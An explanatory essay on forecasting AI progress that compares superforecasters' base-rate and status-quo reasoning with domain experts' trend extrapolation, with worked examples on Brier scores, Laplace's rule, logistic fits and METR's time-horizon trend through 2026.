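# Base rates or trend lines: how generalist forecasters and AI experts predict AI progress, and which method has done better

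## The two kinds of forecaster and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how they will affect the economy and society. Two groups have produced many of the best-known forecasts. Generalist forecasters answer questions in many fields, from elections to oil prices, and are judged on their accuracy. The most accurate generalists, whom researchers identified in forecasting tournaments, are called superforecasters. Domain experts work in AI research or the AI industry, or study AI's economics or policy. Their advantage is knowledge of the subject.

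The two groups have a reputation for reasoning differently. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the time horizon has risen over the past year from one hour to two and then to four, doubling every six months. A forecaster who thinks that fast growth rarely lasts might expect it to level off at around six hours a year from now, while one who extends the trend would predict sixteen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI experts and superforecasters both forecast this measure.

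The levelling-off forecast relies on a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. The sixteen-hour forecast is a trend extrapolation. The methods don't divide neatly between the two groups, and both groups have forecast too low. On three tests covered by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, language models scored well above what participants had expected, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. But according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher who made predictions in January 2026 found the ones about software engineering "much too conservative" by the following month.

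Two questions remain. Do generalists and domain experts really use different methods, or is the difference mostly one of reputation? Which method has given more accurate forecasts, on what kinds of question and how far ahead?

### Where superforecasters come from

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and he began to collect predictions that he could later check. He published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), he had gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. Most of the predictions were for one, three or five years ahead.

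Specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to beat specialists from other fields. They also had trouble beating a rule that extrapolated base rates, at least for leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. Style of thinking made some difference. "Foxes", who felt less need than "hedgehogs" to reach a settled answer, made better forecasts.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the specialists did, and say the study never showed them to be no better than chimps throwing darts. People often describe the result as a complete failure for the specialists. Harford (2026), for example, writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that they were barely more predictive than the chimps. The specialists had little reason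 to try hard, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and held no contest with public winners.

The same 2023 paper scores some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The paper acknowledges that the samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude.

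The superforecasters came out of a later and much larger exercise. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, began a series of tournaments in which five university teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. By 2015 its thousands of volunteers had made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

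*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the selection worked. The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see other people's forecasts, work in teams, or trade in a prediction market. Some also took about 45 minutes of training. At the end of the year, the project took the five best performers from each condition, 60 people in all and roughly the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams of twelve.

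The superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin in their second year, when their scores should have drifted back towards the average if their first-year success had been luck. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Working alongside other strong forecasters probably helped them, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the project partly discovered its superforecasters and partly created them. Many of the same people now forecast AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated survey, known as LEAP, that began in 2025. Most of the superforecasters on its panel qualified through the original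 tournament, and others qualified through the public site Good Judgment Open.

In its training module on probability, the project told forecasters to look for reference classes, the sets of comparable past cases from which base rates come. It also told them to extrapolate over time when a quantity varied continuously, so extending trends was part of the generalists' method from the start. The project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Forecasts about AI often look to 2030 or 2040, and a good record on three-month questions about politics cannot by itself establish skill over such long periods.

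### Who counts as a domain expert

"AI expert" covers people who do very different work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the LEAP panel as having 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, alongside 60 superforecasters. Policy researchers are the largest group, at about a third of the experts. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia).

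*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists typically forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Electricity is a well-known precedent for such a delay, since its productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after it was first adopted. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly because electricity did is reasoning from a reference class, as a superforecaster might.

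The phrase "experts extrapolate" fits modellers best. They derive their dates from an explicit quantitative model, usually fitted to past trends in computing power or measured performance. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses METR's time horizons to help predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A professor filling in a survey may have no model and simply give a judgement. Laboratory staff may know about systems that outsiders have not seen. The policy researchers probably do not share a method, because they come from organisations as different as Brookings, a general think tank, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends.

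So far, these differences barely show up in the forecasts. The LEAP researchers compared each pair of expert groups on each question where either a higher or a lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Individual experts disagree widely, but their professions are a poor guide to whether they expect more or less progress.

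### Probabilities, medians and resolution

A probability forecast puts a number on how likely an event is. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Words convey likelihood less clearly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30%, but their report told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The person who wrote the phrase meant "not too good", and Kennedy reportedly thought it meant better odds, as Mellers and colleagues relate.

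When a question asks for a quantity or a date, forecasters often give a median, which is the value they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. This is easy to confuse with "the median expert", the person whose answer is in the middle when all the experts' answers are put in order. That middle answer can give an impression of certainty even when the answers on either side of it are far apart.

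A question resolves when its answer is settled, and researchers can then score the forecasts. One question in the IARPA tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. He resigned in November 2011, so the question resolved as yes. Good questions pass what Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer without asking what the question means. "Will AI transform the economy by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as transforming the economy.

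A question's wording can greatly change the answers. A 2023 survey of AI researchers included two questions that will not resolve soon. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to framing and partly to the second question requiring deployment as well as capability.

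### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 25%, and it happens. The first scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and the second scores (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625, which is better but still poor.

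| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The error is squared so that exaggerating or hedging makes a forecaster's expected score worse. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score over many such events is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true chance gives the best expected score.

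One event can't show who is the better forecaster. If our two forecasters keep giving 10% and 25% on a long run of similar questions, the one who says 25% scores better only if more than 17.5% of the events happen. Below that rate, the many small gains from saying 10% outweigh the occasional large loss. Forecasters are harder to compare on AI because a single surprise, such as a much better model, can decide a dozen questions the same way, so a dozen misses may be little more evidence than one.

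Published scores use different scales. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for both outcomes, "it happens" and "it does not", so their scores for yes-or-no questions are twice the one-sided scores in the table above. In the tournament's second year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 on the two-sided scale in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last. Forecasters who worked alone without training averaged 0.46 and 0.26. Both groups improved as the deadline approached, so a fair comparison needs forecasts made on the same date as well as on the same questions.

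ForecastBench, a project that compares human forecasters with AI systems, now reports a Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the index converts the Brier score to a scale where 100% is perfect foresight and 50% is the result of always giving a 50% probability. The typical superforecaster gets 68.9, according to Harford, and ordinary people average 62.8. The best specialised AI forecasters reach 68.8, but they answered different questions from the superforecasters, and the adjustment for difficulty relies on a statistical extrapolation.

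The Brier score does not apply directly to a median forecast of a quantity, so researchers look at how far the forecast missed and in which direction.

### Why so many forecasts are about benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across dozens of school and professional subjects. Benchmarks suit forecasting because a forecast can be checked by looking up the best score on the chosen date. They also provide a record of past scores, so one forecaster can extend the trend while another stays close to the latest score.

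Short-run questions with objective answers are less good at capturing what people want to know. A high mathematics score is a rigorous result, but its relevance to AI's effect on employment, for example, is debatable. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-run questions may bear only loosely on the long-run outcome, while the questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. The paper recommends asking a mixture of the two.

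Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum, and test questions sometimes leak into the data on which developers train their models, as Sarma and colleagues note. Saturation makes the two forecasting methods harder to compare, because a score out of 100 has to flatten as it nears the top. A forecaster who predicted levelling off can therefore be right even while the underlying ability keeps growing. METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR still needs tasks long enough to test the systems.

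## How forecasting from base rates and the status quo works

Suppose a forecaster who works from base rates wants to estimate the chance that a prime minister will leave office within a year. The forecaster first looks at how often other prime ministers leave. If about 15 in 100 leave office in a typical year (an invented figure), the starting estimate is 15%. The forecaster then adjusts it for this prime minister's situation. A thin majority in parliament might justify 20%, and an open revolt in the party 35%. After that, the forecaster updates the estimate as news arrives, usually by a few percentage points at a time.

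*Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) recommends starting a forecast with the question "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" Superforecasters ask this even about events that look unique, such as a stand-off between a new Greek government and its creditors.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. Weaker forecasters tended to re-enter their first number or make rare, large revisions. Those who made small changes owed their advantage to better first estimates, so the small changes are partly a sign that there was little to correct. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters also make large changes when the news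 is informative enough, though a typical change is from 0.4 to 0.35.

### The outside view and the inside view

The advice to start from similar cases owes a lot to a textbook project in Israel in the 1970s. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a high-school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. His own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's because he had not connected it with what he knew about other teams. Kahneman relates in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the book took eight more years and that nobody used it.

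Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two approaches. Forecasters taking the inside view work from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far. Those taking the outside view treat the case as one of a class and look at how the others turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not offer the story as proof. He argues that a big project can go wrong in many ways, most of them too unlikely to plan for, and that the record of past projects already includes such troubles. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which he wrote with Dan Lovallo in 1993, attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view's reliance on plans and scenarios.

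The team had also extrapolated a trend from the pace of the first two chapters, but those chapters were easier than the rest, and the team's enthusiasm was probably at its peak when it wrote them.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, turned the outside view into a calculation. Their example is a publisher predicting the sales of a new book. The publisher chooses a class of similar books and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. An editor who has read the manuscript guesses 12,000. The editor then judges how predictable sales are, for instance by estimating how often they could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better. If the answer is 80% of the time, predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The forecast starts at the class average and moves 0.6 of the way towards the editor's guess:

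4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor forecasting a book's sales should use the average for similar books if sales are completely unpredictable, and the editor's own guess if the editor can predict them perfectly. Similarly, how far an AI researcher's judgement should move a forecast from the base rate depends on how well such researchers have predicted AI progress before.

This procedure will seldom predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this but argued that a forecaster who tries to identify the few exceptional cases will wrongly pick many ordinary ones. They also warned at the time that nobody had systematically tested it.

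### Events that have never happened

Base rates are harder to find for something that has never happened. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a number anyway. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, that the years are independent, and that before any evidence comes in, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next k years is

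k / (n + k + 1).

For the very next year this gives 1/(n + 2). If that year also passes without the event, the chance for the year after is 1/(n + 3), and so on. The chance of getting through all k years without the event is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1).

Almost all the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the rule. After ten years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next three is 3/14, or about 21%.

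The same assumptions cover events that have sometimes happened. An event that occurred s times in n trials has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of occurring on the next trial. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used this approach to estimate how many of their machine-written forecasting questions would need cancelling. A human checker found 3 such questions in a sample of 100, which gave an estimate of 4/102, or 3.9%.

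Now suppose AI systems take the same test every year, and the milestone is a score of 90%. The best score is 17% in the first year and rises by 7 points a year, reaching 80% in the tenth. No system has scored 90% in those ten years, so Laplace's rule gives a 21% chance that one will in the next three. But at the current pace the best score will pass 90% in two years, and even at half that pace it will pass 90% in three.

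The rule would give the same 21% if the score had stayed at 17% for the whole decade. Its estimate also falls when it should rise. If the best score climbs to 87% after another year, there are now eleven years without the milestone, and the chance for the next three years drops to 3/15, or 20%, although only three points remain. This happens because the rule does not use the distance to the threshold or the speed at which the score is approaching it. It depends mainly on the assumption that the chance of reaching 90% is the same every year, which is false when the score is rising steadily.

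The rule makes more sense for an event that shows no visible sign of getting closer. Even then, the result depends on the year from which the forecaster starts counting. A forecaster who starts in 1956, when a summer workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, counts 70 years without the milestone and gets a probability of 3/74, or about 4%.

### Why tournaments reward the habit

Forecasting questions about wars, leaders and treaties usually ask whether something notable will happen by a deadline, and most often it doesn't. In autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues had AI systems write 1,499 questions, on subjects such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy over Gaza, that would resolve by the end of the year. Of these, 29.1% resolved yes. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, the figure is about 30%.

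A forecaster who knew only that figure and answered 29% to every one of these questions would have a Brier score of about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The best AI model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. Answering with the base rate alone therefore achieves more than a third of the model's improvement over always answering 50%.

More specific base rates do better still. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) covers 40 questions about whether facts on Wikipedia pages would change, of which 22.5% resolved yes. Five asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, and all five resolved yes. Ten asked whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%, and all ten resolved no. The overall rate would have been a poor forecast for both groups, while a forecaster who expected no change would have been right on all fifteen questions.

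Short deadlines also make the status quo a safer forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament whose 398 questions stayed open for 87 days on average, and none for longer than about eight months. If a leader has a 15% chance of leaving office in any given year, the chance is about 4% over three months and about 80% over ten years.

These figures come from a formula that actuaries use and that Tetlock and colleagues recommend for long-range risks. If the chance of an event is f each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war would become a 63.4% risk over a century if the yearly risk stayed constant and the years were independent. Some people average the yearly figures instead and conclude that the risk for the century is also 1%.

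A base-rate forecast can therefore match a no-change forecast over three months but differ completely from it over ten years. Someone who has learned from short-term questions that little happens may also expect little change by 2035, even though the same base rate could imply change over that longer period.

### The case for conservative forecasts

Armstrong, Green and Graefe, who study business forecasting, make a more general case for caution. Their *Golden rule of forecasting* (2015) advises forecasters to "be conservative" and gives 28 guidelines for doing so. They found 105 papers that compared forecasts made with and without these practices, and 102 of them supported the guidelines. Following a guideline reduced errors by 31% on average, so ignoring one raised them by about 44%, the figure in their reply to critics, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015).

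Some of this evidence is about reference classes. In one experiment, experts predicted the decisions people would make in eight conflicts, including takeover battles and threats of war. Unaided, they did little better than random guessing. When experts first listed similar past cases and rated how similar they were, the resulting forecasts had 25% less error than guessing, and 39% less where the expert had thought of at least two cases. In a study of software costs, the two teams that recalled details of similar projects made errors 82% smaller than those of the five teams that recalled none, but seven teams is a very small sample.

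Many of the 28 guidelines, such as averaging several people's forecasts and writing down reasons why a forecast might be wrong, have nothing to do with expecting less change. So not all of the 102 supportive papers are evidence for favouring the status quo. Armstrong and colleagues started from the narrower idea that uncertain forecasters should predict less change, but gave it up because existing knowledge sometimes supports a large change. They now define a conservative forecast as one that fits what people have learned about the situation and about forecasting methods.

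They still advise forecasters to shrink many trends, a practice called damping, but not a long, steady trend whose causes are still at work. Their example is Moore's law, which they describe as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. They write that it would not be conservative to assume the law was weakening without strong evidence that the causes had changed. By this definition, someone who extends a trend in AI performance could be making the conservative forecast.

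The definition leaves much room for disagreement about what existing knowledge supports. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss the UN climate panel's warming forecasts as the product of invalid methods, but most climate scientists would say that the physics of greenhouse gases is the kind of knowledge the rule calls for. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary in the same journal issue, welcomes the main ideas but describes the rule as aimed at the "average" situation. The two kinds of forecaster disagree in large part about whether AI is an average situation.

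### Choosing the reference class

The test with a best score of 80% also shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of reference class. The question is still whether an AI system will score 90% within three years. The counts below for technologies and promises are invented, and the test's record comes from the example.

| Reference class | What the forecaster finds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
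| Past technologies | 12 of 40 met their next performance target within three years | 30% |
| Past AI promises | 3 of 20 public predictions of an AI achievement came true on time | 15% |
| Past years of the same benchmark | The score rose by at least 10 points in all 3 separate three-year periods | 80% |

The 80% comes from Laplace's assumptions, which turn three successes in three trials into 4/5. Each reference class has a flaw. The technologies are numerous, but they might include jet engines and batteries, which have little in common with a test for AI systems. The promises are about AI, but people who make bold public predictions may be unusually optimistic, and many of their predictions were probably about feats that no system was close to achieving. The benchmark's own history is the closest match but has only three cases.

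The earlier calculation used the same ten years of scores and gave 21%. It counted the years in which a system had reached 90%, while this one counts the periods in which the score rose by ten points. A forecaster can get either answer without making an arithmetic error.

Kahneman and Tversky recognised the trade-off in choosing a reference class. For a publisher forecasting a novel's sales, the class of all hardcover novels gives a solid average but mixes very different books. The author's other books are a more natural comparison, but the new one may sell far more or far fewer copies than any of them. The educational website Conceptually, in *Reference class forecasting*, calls arguments over which class to use "reference class tennis". One person says that a book takes a year to write because most books do, and another replies that this one is a cookbook and cookbooks take more than five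 years.

Defenders of the method blame people who choose their reference classes loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had stretched the term to cover many other habits, such as deferring to surveys or distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all. He found that people also applied the term to trend extrapolation, but called the same extrapolation an inside view when it came with an argument for choosing that trend. In his view, a proper reference class needs a larger sample and a tight analogy, and a looser comparison is merely an analogy that should not be given the method's credibility. He wanted to keep using reference classes but drop the phrase "outside view".

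This is a fair defence of the method, but it narrows the range of questions the method can answer. If a reference class must be large and closely matched, many questions about AI have none. Kahneman and Tversky, who originated the outside view, accepted this limit for some questions, such as when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. They wrote that an expert with so little relevant past data has to rely on the details of the case. They also used a trend for a long-range question about England's share of a future transport market in 2000, suggesting that a forecaster start from England's current share of the market in various technologies and adjust for the long-term trend.

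### What a "status quo" forecast holds constant

For a quantity that is already growing, "the status quo will continue" can mean several things. Suppose, as an invented example, that the time horizon of AI systems was one hour in 2024, two hours in 2025 and four hours in 2026. A forecaster could extend these figures in any of the following ways.

| What stays constant | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
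| The level (4 hours) | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| The yearly gain (2 hours) | 6 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| The growth rate (doubling) | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |

One forecaster predicts that AI will never manage an eight-hour task, another that it will in 2028, and a third that it will in 2027. For 2029, their highest forecast of the task length AI can manage is eight times the lowest, yet each can claim to have assumed that things will go on as they are.

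The choice of what to hold constant hardly matters for many of the questions on which superforecasters built their records. If a border has not moved for fifty years, its yearly gain and growth rate are both zero, so all three versions give the same forecast. But for the AI series, holding the level constant means predicting that progress stops immediately, and holding the yearly gain constant means predicting that growth slows from 100% a year to 50%, then 33%, then 25%.

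## How trend extrapolation works

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that growth will continue at its past rate. They choose a measure, plot its past values, fit a line to them and extend the line. A quantity that grows by a similar percentage every year curves upward on a plot, so they first take logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition and make the curve roughly straight.

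The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1. For the invented time horizons of one, two and four hours in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the logarithms are 0, 1 and 2. They lie on a straight line that rises by 1 a year, so the time horizon doubles every year. Extending the line to 2029 gives a logarithm of 5, which is a time horizon of 2⁵, or 32, hours.

Real measurements scatter, so the forecaster looks for the line with the smallest total squared error:

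log₂(h) = a + b × t

Here h is the time horizon, t is the date in years and b is the number of doublings a year. The doubling time is 1/b, so b = 1.74 gives 0.57 years, or about seven months.

On a logarithmic scale, predicting four seconds when the answer is two seconds is as large an error as predicting four hours when the answer is two hours. Old, weak systems therefore affect the trend line as much as recent ones do.

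### Scores with a ceiling

A benchmark score cannot rise exponentially, or even in a straight line, for long, because the maximum is 100%. The invented test from the previous section went from 17% to 80%. If it then gained seven points a year, it would reach 101% three years later.

Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to such scores. This curve suits a test with a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between, because a system that improves steadily gains few points at first, many in the middle and few near the end.

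The curve becomes a straight line if the forecaster converts each score to odds and takes the logarithm. A score of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. On a logistic curve, equal periods of time multiply the odds by equal amounts, so these four rises are all about the same size:

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.0 |
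| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 2.3 |
| 50% to 67% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% to 95% | 9.0 | 19.0 | 2.1 |

If a score starts at 2% and its odds double every year, it reaches 7.5% after two years, 25% after four and 57% after six. A forecaster who counts percentage points will probably treat the first year's rise, from 2% to 4%, as negligible.

A logistic curve through the first and last scores of the invented test puts it at 91.5% after three more years instead of 101%.

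This works because the ceiling is known. For a measure with no known maximum, the forecaster would have to estimate the ceiling from the data, and the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to the growth of time horizons. With no sign of a slowdown in the data, tiny differences between measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

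### How quickly the error grows

Progress is faster in some years than in others, so even a forecaster with the right method will make errors. A common model of this is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the measure rises each year by the same average amount, the drift, plus or minus a random amount of typical size K. Later years don't tend to offset an unusually fast one, so it raises the level in all the years that follow.

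If the forecaster has m years of data and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error (its average squared size) is roughly

K² (τ + τ²/m).

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used this kind of formula to test forecasts of technology costs. The first part covers the random change in each future year, which has variance K², so τ years add K²τ. The second part covers error in the drift, which the forecaster estimates by averaging m past yearly changes. That average has variance K²/m. Any error in it repeats every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or K²τ²/m.

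The typical error is the square root of the total. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be too high or too low if K were half a doubling a year, which is an invented figure.

| Years ahead | With 6 years of data | With 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 14.7 |

The length of the record hardly matters for next year's forecast, but it matters a great deal for a forecast ten years ahead, because most of the error then comes from having the growth rate slightly wrong. The growth-rate error equals all the other error combined when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. This assumes no lasting change in the growth rate, so the real errors could be larger.

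### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known trend line in AI forecasting. The METR team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person about a second. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30.

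The researchers then timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and for each system the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is how long the task takes people, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

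The horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour might therefore have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and, on the same curve, a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each project. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced one.

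Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Extending the trend, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

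The researchers calculated the interval for the doubling time by resampling tasks and attempts. It shows how much the estimate might change with another set of similar tasks, but not whether growth will continue at that rate.

In January 2026 METR revised the measure, expanding it to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of that drop came from the change in tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same.

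### From early 2025 to late 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised tasks. Starting from there, a horizon that doubled every seven months would have doubled twice in the fourteen months to April 2026, reaching four hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would have doubled about 3.25 times, reaching about 9.5 hours.

METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days from models released since 2024. The table extends all three rates from the same starting point.

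| Doubling time | February 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 3.3 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 hours | 9.5 hours | 29 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 hours | 28 hours | 145 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Projections at the slow and middle rates were below that even for April. But the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which rules out only the seven-month rate.

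The comparison unfairly favors the two faster rates, because METR calculated them in January 2026, when most of the period was over. A forecaster in early 2025 had only the seven-month trend line and a few hints that growth had sped up.

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who writes Planned Obsolescence, had more recent data when she made her January 2026 predictions, which proved too cautious. She extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and got a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. She then raised her median to 24 hours to allow for some recent acceleration. By early March, she expected the end-of-year horizon to exceed 100 hours, if horizons that long could still be measured.

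When METR posted its time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. There is therefore no precise figure for spring 2026 to compare with the forecasts.

METR published its newest estimates, which include much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, but this figure is approximate because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The middle rate comes closest, at 29 hours. The seven-month rate gives an estimate that is too low by a factor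 of five, and the 89-day rate gives one that is too high by a factor of nearly four.

### Choosing where the trend starts

All three forecasters in the table could say they had just extended METR's trend. They differ only in which models they included, but the highest forecast for November 2026 is 18 times the lowest.

A long record gives a steadier estimate of the growth rate, as the error formula shows, but it may include years when AI companies built their systems differently. Using a short record makes it possible to detect a real change sooner, but also makes it easier to mistake chance variation for one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the long run. He interpreted this as progress somewhat but not much faster than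 before.

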